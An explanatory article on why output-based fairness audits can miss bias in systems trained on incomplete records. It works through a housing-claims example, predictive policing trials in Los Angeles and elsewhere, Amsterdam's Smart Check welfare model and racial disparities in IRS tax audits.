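# Limits of output-based fairness audits for systems trained on biased data

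## What does an output-based fairness audit measure?

An output-based fairness audit compares a system's decisions or scores across groups of people, such as women and men or different ethnic groups, without examining how the system's training data was produced. Agencies and companies run such audits on software that picks tax returns for inspection, flags benefit claims, ranks job applicants or estimates who will reoffend. Most of this software learns from records of past cases, which are rarely complete. Police find only some crimes, doctors diagnose only some illnesses, and inspectors open only some files. If they detect a larger share of cases in one group than in another, the software learns that difference in detection along with any real difference between the groups. An auditor who checks the software against the same records may not notice the problem.

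### From an event to an audit

In an invented city that pays a housing allowance, some claims contain an error that leads to an overpayment. The *true outcome* is whether a claim contains such an error, regardless of whether anyone discovers it. If an inspector finds the error or a neighbour reports the claimant, a clerk enters "error" in the database. This entry is the *recorded outcome*, which developers call the label. If nobody discovers the error, the claim looks the same in the database as a correct one. The *detection rate* is the probability that an error is recorded.

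The city gives several years of claims to a developer, who trains a model to predict the recorded outcome from a claim's details. The model scores each new claim, and inspectors examine every claim that scores above a threshold. The auditor then works from a list of claims that shows each claimant's group, the system's decision and usually the recorded outcome. The list includes claims with errors that nobody found, which are recorded as correct.

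Labels differ most from the facts they are meant to record when the labels are themselves someone's decisions. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives the example of a policing system that is meant to predict crime but is trained on arrests. If officers patrol one group more heavily, that group's arrest rate is no longer comparable with other groups' rates.

### The usual measures

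Suppose the auditor runs the city's system over 2,000 of last year's claims, 1,000 from each of two groups. The city has already closed these files, so the system's flags cannot affect which errors the inspectors found.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, recorded error | 44 | 11 |
| Flagged, no recorded error | 156 | 39 |
| Not flagged, recorded error | 16 | 19 |
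| Not flagged, no recorded error | 784 | 931 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system flags, refers or chooses. Here it is 20% for group A (200 of 1,000) and 5% for group B (50 of 1,000). The *impact ratio* is one group's rate divided by the other's, which is 4.0 for A relative to B and 0.25 for B relative to A. The UK benefits department calls this ratio "relative likelihood" in its fraud assessment. An auditor can calculate both measures without knowing whether any of the claims were wrong.

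The remaining measures all need a recorded outcome:

- The *hit rate*, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that the records show to be correct flags. It is 22% in both groups (44 of 200 and 11 of 50).
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a recorded error whom the system flags anyway. It is 16.6% in group A (156 of 940) and 4.0% in group B (39 of 970).
- *Calibration* is the property that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the recorded outcome. If the system gives only two scores, high for flagged claims and low for the rest, it is calibrated: 22% of high-scoring claims and 2% of low-scoring claims have a recorded error, whichever group they come from.

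So the same system, on the same files, has equal hit rates and perfect calibration but flags blameless members of group A four times as often as blameless members of group B. Buyl and De Bie describe the same conflict in a real case, the dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Critics found a far higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Supporters replied that defendants with the same score had similar recorded reoffending rates, whatever their race. Researchers later proved that when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, a score cannot have both calibration and equal error rates except in trivial cases.

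Choosing among these measures is a much-debated question of values. The quality of the records is a separate problem that affects all of them. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out that calibration and false positive rates both assume the label is true. They add that researchers often concede that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The formulas make this assumption easy to overlook. For instance, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines one of its measures against a "true label", but an auditor usually has only the recorded label.

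### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for a worrying impact ratio comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, and three other federal bodies adopted common guidelines on hiring tests. Under those guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), which the commission has since removed, applied this rule to software. In its example, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass an algorithmically scored personality test. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.50, below the threshold of 0.80.

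Auditors who do not know in advance which group a system will favor often turn the rule into a range, treating the difference between groups as too small to matter if the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25. The upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one and does not appear in the guidelines.

The guidelines also include exceptions that the band leaves out. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Discouragement matters for any audit of outputs because selection rates don't include people who never applied.

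Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, also note that the ratio changes if the auditor counts the bad outcome instead of the good one. In the housing example, the ratio of flags is 4.0, which fails by a wide margin. But the same system leaves 80% of group A and 95% of group B unflagged, and 80 divided by 95 is 0.84, which passes.

Watkins and colleagues also stress that violating the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find unlawful disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, while regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court. Programmers nonetheless built the rule into popular fairness toolkits, often under the name "disparate impact", as if it were the full legal test.

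The threshold's official standing is now in doubt. In December 2026 the commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report from SHRM, an association of personnel managers. The National Law Review had earlier reported that the rule was projected to take effect in January 2027, and that the commission had assured other agencies they could continue to apply the guidelines. The threshold will probably remain in use after the guidelines are rescinded, because so much software and so many audit methods already contain it.

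### Two baselines

An auditor who finds that a system flags 20% of a group needs a *baseline* to compare that figure with, usually random selection or human selection.

If the city selected 250 claims at random, it would expect to draw about 125 from each group. About 4.5% of the draws would be hits, because 90 of the 2,000 claims have a recorded error. The system's hit rate is 22%, so it does better than chance, at least for errors that somebody had already found. Random selection would also flag both groups at the same rate on average, so the auditor can use it as a neutral baseline for the ratio of 4.0.

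Human selection means the choices that staff made before the system arrived, or make alongside it. Suppose caseworkers on their own would have opened 210 claims from group A and 40 from group B. Their impact ratio would be 5.25, so the system's 4.0 looks like an improvement. This comparison tests only whether the system is worse than the staff, so a system can pass while treating the groups very differently if the staff treated them even more differently. A system can also do better than chance but worse than the staff, so an auditor who reports only one of these comparisons tells readers little about the other.

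### Why auditors work from outputs

The most obvious reason to audit outputs is that it requires little data. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs each person's group and the decision they received, but not the model, its code or its training data. Group data can be hard to collect because people often hesitate to disclose their ethnicity or sexual orientation, but it is still far easier to get than a vendor's source code. For an employer who buys a screening tool, comparing outcomes across groups may be the only check available. It is worth doing because the EEOC warned in 2023 that an employer could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool was harmless.

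Outputs also help agencies decide what to investigate. The commission described the four-fifths rule as "practical and easy-to-administer", a way to draw a first inference and prompt further questions. Its investigators long used employers' annual counts of workers by race and sex in a similar way. The counts were rarely enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators looked at, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission voted in December 2026 to stop collecting them. Its chair argued that the counts encouraged employers to make decisions based on race and sex, while a former general counsel said the agency was losing a quick way to decide which employers to look at.

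The law can also let an initial check of impact ratios end the inquiry. Under the "bottom line" provision of the EEOC guidelines, if a hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its separate parts. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools likewise center on impact ratios.

### Disparity and discrimination

The measures above establish only *disparities*, which are differences between groups in how often something happens to them, whatever the cause. Calling a disparity discriminatory makes a further claim about its cause or about whether anyone can justify it.

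In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie plot. Their overall rate was lower because they were more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. The overall disparity was therefore poor evidence that admissions staff preferred men.

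A disparity may also reflect a difference in true outcomes, and in some cases it plainly does. In the early 1990s researchers documented very high rates of diabetes among Native Americans. Congress responded with a dedicated programme, and diabetes-related complications fell by 30–50% over the next 16 years (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*). A health service that treated this disparity as an error and corrected for it would have done harm. In the housing example, however, the larger number of errors in group A's files does not by itself show that the group makes more errors.

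American lawyers disagree about how much weight a disparity should carry. Under the statute, a claimant must first show that a specific practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the claimant may respond with an equally effective alternative that has less impact. The guidelines favoured the claimant by treating a test with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer had formally validated it. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected that reading in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that imbalances have many innocent causes and that employers should be liable only where the circumstances indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, though it still accepted statistics as one kind of evidence. Burrows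 (2026), a former chair of the commission, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She thinks any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that workers need this protection most when even the employer can't explain a rejection. Neither side thinks an impact ratio settles a case, and an output-based audit supplies evidence only for the first step.

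### Recorded rates and true rates

Whether a recorded disparity reflects a real one depends on detection. If nobody enters an error against a person who made none, then for any group

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate.

Dividing the equation for group A by the equation for group B gives

true rate of A / true rate of B = (recorded rate of A / recorded rate of B) ÷ (detection rate of A / detection rate of B).

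In the housing example, the recorded rates are 6% and 3%, a ratio of 2. Suppose inspectors find 60% of the errors in group A and 30% of those in group B. Then each group has errors in 10% of its claims, and the whole recorded disparity comes from where inspectors looked. If they find 60% in both groups, the true rates are 10% and 5%, and the recorded ratio is accurate. If they find 30% in group A and 60% in group B, the true rates are 20% and 5%, so the true ratio is 4, twice the recorded one. All three situations are compatible with every number in the table above, and therefore with the same hit rates, false positive rates and calibration.

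Unequal detection can also hide a disparity. Shanmugam and Pierson cite intimate partner violence, which doctors diagnose in only about 25% of true cases, with a probability that varies between racial groups. If doctors miss a larger share of cases in the group where it is more common, the two groups can look equally affected. Records alone cannot distinguish a rare condition from one that people rarely report. Shanmugam and Pierson therefore assume that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. This lets them estimate the ratio between the groups' true rates, but not the rates themselves. They also offer checks that can show the assumption is false but cannot confirm it.

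## Is a system fair if it does no worse than the human decisions it replaces?

Before an agency adopts a risk-scoring system, its staff choose whom to check, and they have their own biases. Officials therefore often defend a system by comparing it with the staff. They argue that the system has made nothing worse if it selects people from each group in about the same proportions as before. Researchers working with the Los Angeles police tested a claim of this kind in a randomized trial.

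### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three Los Angeles Police Department divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) tried software that forecasts where crime will happen. Mohler, Short and colleagues reported the effects on crime in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used arrest records from the same trial to test whether the software had changed the ethnic mix of people arrested.

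The software divided each division into boxes 500 feet on a side, about the size of a city block. It scored every box using the past year's reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds a boost that fades over the following days. θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how fast it fades. The boxes with the highest scores went on the day's map.

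A human crime analyst in each division drew a map every day to compete with the algorithm's, after studying crime maps and recent reports for at least an hour and a half. The analysts mostly placed boxes where crimes had just occurred, which Mohler and colleagues call "box-on-the-dots". A random number generator then decided which map officers received for the next 24 hours. The maps differed only in where the boxes were, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time between calls. The researchers dropped the days when an analyst was absent, which left 261 days with analyst maps and 249 with algorithm maps.

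The design is strong because the same officers worked the same neighborhoods under both kinds of map, so any difference in results too large for chance must come from the maps. The software was better at forecasting, with 4.2% of the target crimes falling inside its boxes against 2.2% for the analysts. At average patrol levels, patrols in the software's boxes were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime, compared with a 3.5% drop for the analysts' boxes that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brantingham and colleagues concede that these estimates are too imprecise to show that the software cut crime by more than the analysts did.

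Two of the arrest study's three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, had a commercial interest in its result. According to the disclosure in the journal version, they co-founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing to police forces, and serve as its directors. Of the original trial's other authors, three sat on PredPol's board of advisors and two worked for police forces. The Markup (2020), a news outlet, described the arrest study as the founders' answer to critics who had warned about biased arrests. The commercial interest is a good reason to check the analysis, and the published tables are detailed enough for anyone to do so.

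### Who was arrested, and where

Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for all offenses, both across each division and inside the boxes. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so they scaled its algorithm figures up to match.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division, analyst days | 1,016 | 1,614 | 2,840 |
| Arrests in the whole division, algorithm days | 1,092 | 1,531 | 2,702 |
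| Arrests inside the boxes, analyst days | 33 | 34 | 102 |
| Arrests inside the boxes, algorithm days | 61 | 57 | 208 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes, analyst days | 14.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes, algorithm days | 8.5 | 5.6 | 10.7 |

Their main test compared the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested on the two kinds of day in each division, then combined the results. The p-value was 0.70 for the divisions as a whole and 0.40 for the boxes. If the choice of map had no effect on who was arrested, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 70% and 40% of the time. They concluded that the software had not led to biased arrests.

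But arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software's better forecasts, since its boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes. Relative to reported crime, arrests were about level in two divisions and clearly lower in Foothill. Because this adjustment compares one set of places with another, it cannot show whether officers inside a box were more likely to arrest a Black suspect than a white one for the same conduct.

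Arrests across the divisions did not rise, so officers may have made arrests inside the boxes that they would otherwise have made a few streets away. In Southwest, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 inside the boxes but fell from 1,887 to 1,818 across the whole division.

Even so, such a move matters to the people who live in the boxes, because the software kept choosing the same blocks. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes reappeared on the next day's map and 62% were still there thirty days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analysts' boxes. The ethnic shares of arrests could stay constant across a division while far more of the arrests took place on a few blocks.

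Arrests also make up only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, which number about 1.5 million in a typical year. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that stops and searches could have increased without any rise in arrests. They think this is unlikely, because the share of contacts ending in arrest would have had to fall at the same time, but they had no data to rule it out.

### How large a difference could the trial have missed?

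A high p-value does not show that two quantities are equal, especially when the counts are small. Southwest supplied most of the arrests inside boxes, so it gives the best view of the trial's precision. Black people were 71 of the 102 people arrested there under analyst maps (69.6%) and 158 of the 208 arrested under algorithm maps (76.0%). That is a rise of about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

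√(0.696 × 0.304 / 102 + 0.760 × 0.240 / 208) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −4 to +17 points. The data are therefore compatible with no change, with a slight fall in the Black share of arrests, and with a rise that most people would consider serious. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula treats each arrest as independent and officers sometimes arrest several people in one incident. To measure the difference to within 5 points either way, the researchers would have needed roughly 600 arrests under each kind of map.

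The figures for the whole division are far more precise. Black people made up 66.4% of Southwest's arrests on analyst days and 67.3% on algorithm days, and the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +3 points. This is evidence against a large change in who was arrested across the division. But it is weak evidence about the boxes, which accounted for less than 8% of the division's arrests even on algorithm days. A 6-point rise inside them would have moved the division's figure by only about half a point.

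### Why a shared bias cancels

A larger trial would have narrowed these intervals, but it would still have compared one form of police targeting with another. As with errors in the housing example, the ratio of arrests between two groups equals the ratio of their offenses times the ratio of their detection rates, if officers arrest only people who have committed an offense.

The analysts' boxes might contain 100 offenses by each group, with officers making an arrest for 20% of group A's offenses and 10% of group B's. They would arrest 20 people from A and 10 from B, so A would make up two-thirds of arrests. If the algorithm then sent the same officers to boxes with 200 offenses by each group, they would arrest 40 people from A and 20 from B, and A's share would still be two-thirds. A researcher who compared the two shares would correctly conclude that the new map did not change the ethnic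 mix of arrests.

If the officers had instead arrested 15% of offenders from each group, A's share would have been one-half under both maps, and the researcher would have reported the same null result. The comparison therefore cannot show whether police treat the groups alike or are twice as likely to arrest members of group A, because the ratio of detection rates appears on both sides and cancels. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are "themselves systemically biased", as they would be if Black and Latino people were arrested out of proportion to their offending.

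Both kinds of map relied heavily on recorded crime. Mohler and colleagues note that people underreport all the crimes targeted in the trial, but that both methods are subject to the same underreporting. That is a sound reason to trust the comparison between them. But if the records exaggerated crime in some neighborhoods, both maps could have selected those neighborhoods too often, and the trial had no third map to reveal it.

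The boxes may also have affected how officers behaved. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson had warned that officers who know they are in a predicted crime area may become quicker to suspect the people they meet there. In the Los Angeles trial, officers believed that every box was a high-risk location, whoever had drawn it. Any extra suspicion would have been present on both kinds of day, so it would also have canceled out in the comparison between them.

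Measuring these shared effects would require a control group without the targeting. Mohler and colleagues considered comparing their maps with no policing but rejected this as impractical and unethical. However, a researcher can leave a box off the patrol map while police continue to work in the city.

### Comparing marked boxes with unmarked ones

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found a natural experiment of this kind in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which also used PredPol. On November 20, 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the list of crimes used to generate their daytime boxes. After that, officers received boxes based on the new list, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare old-list boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes, generated by the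 same method, that officers never saw. She adjusted for each block's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, and any overlap with the new boxes.

Sending a box to officers prevented about 3 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a reduction of nearly 30%. Crime did not appear to move to neighboring boxes, since it also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding ones.

The effects on arrests differed by race. For each group, Jabri estimated how many arrests the patrol instruction had added or removed, and divided this by the number she would have expected without it. This adjusts for Black people already making up more of the arrests in these places. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.085 inside the boxes and 0.019 when she included the surrounding ones.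 She also found that arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, shifted disproportionately toward Black people. She could not establish a disparity for serious property crime.

The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on crime. A p-value of 0.085 is only suggestive, and Jabri tested several kinds of arrest, which makes a low value by chance more likely. She had no direct record of where patrols went, and inferred their presence partly from a rise in calls about gunshots. She also measured outcomes by arrests, so a smaller fall in arrests of Black people could mean either that patrols deterred them less or that officers in a marked box caught a larger share of their offences. Jabri considers her results consistent with the second explanation, but arrest data alone cannot separate the two.

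Jabri's findings do not contradict the Los Angeles result, because the two studies have different baselines. Brantingham and colleagues compared boxes chosen by an algorithm with boxes chosen by an analyst, while Jabri compared boxes on the patrol map with boxes left off it. If marking a block for patrol widens racial disparities no matter who marks it, Jabri's method can detect that effect but the Los Angeles trial cannot.

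A trial in Pittsburgh also withheld some predicted locations from the police. Hot spots alternated between receiving extra patrols and serving as controls, and *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes with the patrols. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, the model used only emergency calls and crimes with victims. The university counts four arrests in 20,000 patrols, two for minor drug offenses and two after domestic calls, though the paper reports over 24,000 patrols.

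Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that the program avoided the arrests that critics associate with over-policing. The total of four arrests supports that conclusion, and the police had adopted a community-oriented patrol policy that may explain the low number. But four is far too few to compare arrests by race. If half the people officers met belonged to one group, all four arrests would fall on that group by chance one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time. Even the most lopsided result possible would therefore not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

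### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet the "no worse than staff" standard before using a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers in the city read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, with fewer investigations and a larger share of them justified.

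The city gave journalists unusual access to the model and its results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project's history. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets users see how each factor contributes to a score. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, in which city staff had decided who was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

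The city chose to measure fairness by the *false positive share*, which, unlike the false positive rate, divides the number of people wrongly flagged in a group by the total number of people in the group. Officials wanted the same proportion of each group to face needless investigations.

They first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model flagged 53% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 35% of those with it. A third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants. But because the model flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them, compared with 13.7% of Dutch applicants. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with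 a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do before deploying a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants labeled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the rest, they did the opposite. This weakened the statistical link between a non-Western nationality and suspicion. When they tested the retrained model, the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had almost disappeared. The model also appeared about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*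 entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Smart Check met the city's standard for readiness, but that standard relied on city investigators to decide which flags were wrong. If investigators were readier to see a problem in a migrant's paperwork than in a Dutch applicant's, they would record fewer of the flags on migrants as mistakes, whether the model or a caseworker had raised them. The model could then compare well with caseworkers while both looked fairer to migrants than they were. The journalists report no evidence that investigators had this bias, but the city's test could not have detected it.

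### What happened in the live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model. The model flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents, a group the city had not checked, were wrongly flagged at a higher rate. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

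The mix of training cases explains part of the failure. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A model trained on such a mix tends to give scores that are too high, and the city could have raised the threshold for a flag to compensate. Nobody has found a similarly clear explanation for the reversal between groups.

Chance may have contributed to the difference between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a figure within the range of the earlier test. A 22% higher risk for women would then mean that it wrongly flagged 18.3% of them, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. With these assumed numbers, the pilot was too small to establish either that the model was biased against women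 or that it was fair.

In the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications at the same time. The accounts may differ because, according to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked each application after the model had flagged it. That employee reviewed the model's choices but did not independently choose whom to flag. The groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot were the same ones that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often before. The model may have been no worse than the staff at that point, but without caseworkers' decisions on the same applications, the city could not tell.

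### When "no worse than now" is the right question

Amsterdam returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was also a decision, although the city did not treat it as one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?"

They have a point, because an agency that must keep screening applications has to use some method, and rejecting a flawed system does not spare anyone from the flaws of the old one. In the invented city of the housing example, caseworkers opened 210 files from group A and the system flagged 200, so refusing the system because of its remaining disparity would mean ten more checks on group A. Brantingham and colleagues similarly ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored accurate crime forecasts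 for fear of bias. Jabri's estimate of crimes prevented gives that question some force, since the people who would have been victims also live in the neighborhoods concerned. The relevant evidence for deciding whether to replace current practice is a comparison with it, and a bias common to both options gives no reason to prefer either.

An agency that wants to show a system is no worse than the human decisions it replaces should decide beforehand how much worsening it would tolerate, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the Los Angeles police had been willing to accept a 5-point rise in the Black share of arrests inside the boxes, the Southwest figures would not have shown that the software met that limit, because they are consistent with a rise of up to 17 points. The agency also needs to keep some human decisions running alongside the system, on the same kinds of cases,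 or it will lose its baseline as Amsterdam did. It should measure how many people each method affects and how often it affects the same people again, as well as the proportions between groups.

The defense is weaker when an agency uses the comparison to claim that its system is fair. People who object to the existing process have no reason to be reassured by a new one that matches it. Anke van der Vliet sits on Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates that opposed Smart Check from the start. When she was asked about discrimination by the caseworkers, she replied that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

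Amsterdam has options besides its current staff and the proposed system. Until 2007 it visited every applicant's home, which gave all groups the same selection rate but required many intrusive visits. It could also check fewer people or try to correct the caseworkers' bias directly. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

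## What can a comparison with randomly selected cases reveal?

A random sample of cases can reveal a bias that a system shares with the staff it replaces, because officials' suspicions don't affect which cases are chosen. Agencies use random samples in two ways, but only one is relevant to fairness between groups.

### Two uses of a random sample

The records in the housing example fitted three different situations. Suppose the city's inspectors now draw equal numbers of claims at random from each group and examine them thoroughly enough to find every error. The results would tell the three situations apart:

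| Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Errors in both groups pooled | Ratio of error rates, A to B | Ratio of the system's flags, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 4 | 4 |

The sample can first be used to check whether the system does better than random selection, which requires only the pooled figure. The system's hit rate is 22%, higher than the rate for random selection in every row, so the city could truthfully announce that its system finds roughly two to three times as many errors per check as random selection. The UK benefits department makes this kind of comparison when it describes a fraud model as 2.9 times more effective than random selection.

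The second use is to compare the last two columns. In the first row, the groups make errors equally often, but the system flags group A four times as often. In the third row, the flags match the errors. If a city published only the pooled figure, residents could not tell which of these was true.

A mismatch between flags and errors is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove unfairness, because a system that picks only the few riskiest cases won't necessarily select groups in proportion to their average error rates. A large study of American tax audits shows how much this can matter.

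### Estimating race from names and addresses

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one in 200 individual tax returns. It does not collect taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Black taxpayers nonetheless faced more audits. The team, which included economists at the IRS and the Treasury, analyzed about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed.

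The researchers first estimated the probability that each filer was Black, using first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. Their method treats these three clues as independent among people of the same race, which lets Bayes' rule combine them by multiplication:

odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighborhood ratio

Each ratio measures how much more common the name or neighborhood is among Black people than among others. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen American is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. If a filer's first name is three times as common among Black people, the surname twice as common and the neighborhood four times as common, the odds for that filer are 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3, which is a probability of about 77%.

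They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways that err in opposite directions. In the first, a filer with a 77% probability of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This mixes some Black filers into the non-Black average and some non-Black filers into the Black average, so it tends to understate the gap. The second method fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability that a filer is Black, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap if people with high probabilities have other characteristics that attract audits, such as low incomes. To check the direction of both errors, the researchers matched about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina voter records, which include the race that voters report. Both errors were in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

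The first method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gives a ratio of 4.7. Voter records from six other states supported the same assumptions, and the gap was similar in four other tax years.

### The Earned Income Tax Credit

In the researchers' main breakdown, at least 70% of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that about 19% of taxpayers claimed in 2014. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of non-Black claimants. Other reasonable breakdowns put the share of the gap that arose among claimants between 32% and 83%. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. This explains only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown, though many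 people had assumed it was the explanation.

Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause. Software selects most of these returns without using race, and the IRS conducts 94% of EITC audits by mail. The obvious alternative was that misreporting differed by race. To test this, the researchers needed to know who had misreported, including people the IRS had never chosen to audit.

### Simulating other ways to choose

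Apart from its ordinary audits, the IRS examines a random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. In this sample, Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts. But among claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

The random audits also let the researchers test selection rules that the IRS had never used. They used the randomly audited EITC returns as a stand-in for all EITC returns, since the audit results were already known. They ranked these returns by a rule, selected the top 1.45% (the real audit rate for EITC claimants) and estimated how many claimants of each race it selected. Some rules ranked returns by the amounts that auditors had actually found. No agency could know those amounts in advance, but ranking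 by them shows which returns a perfect predictor would select. Other rules used a model's predictions, based largely on the information available to the IRS.

| How the IRS might choose EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax, perfect prediction | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, model's prediction | 0.45% | 1.71% |
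| Largest overclaimed credits, perfect prediction | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, model's prediction | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had pursued the largest amounts of unpaid tax from any source, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. When Elzayn and colleagues instead ranked returns by overclaimed credits, they got a disparity close to the real one. Government documents describe the main EITC selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, so the researchers conclude that this choice of target is an important cause of the disparity.

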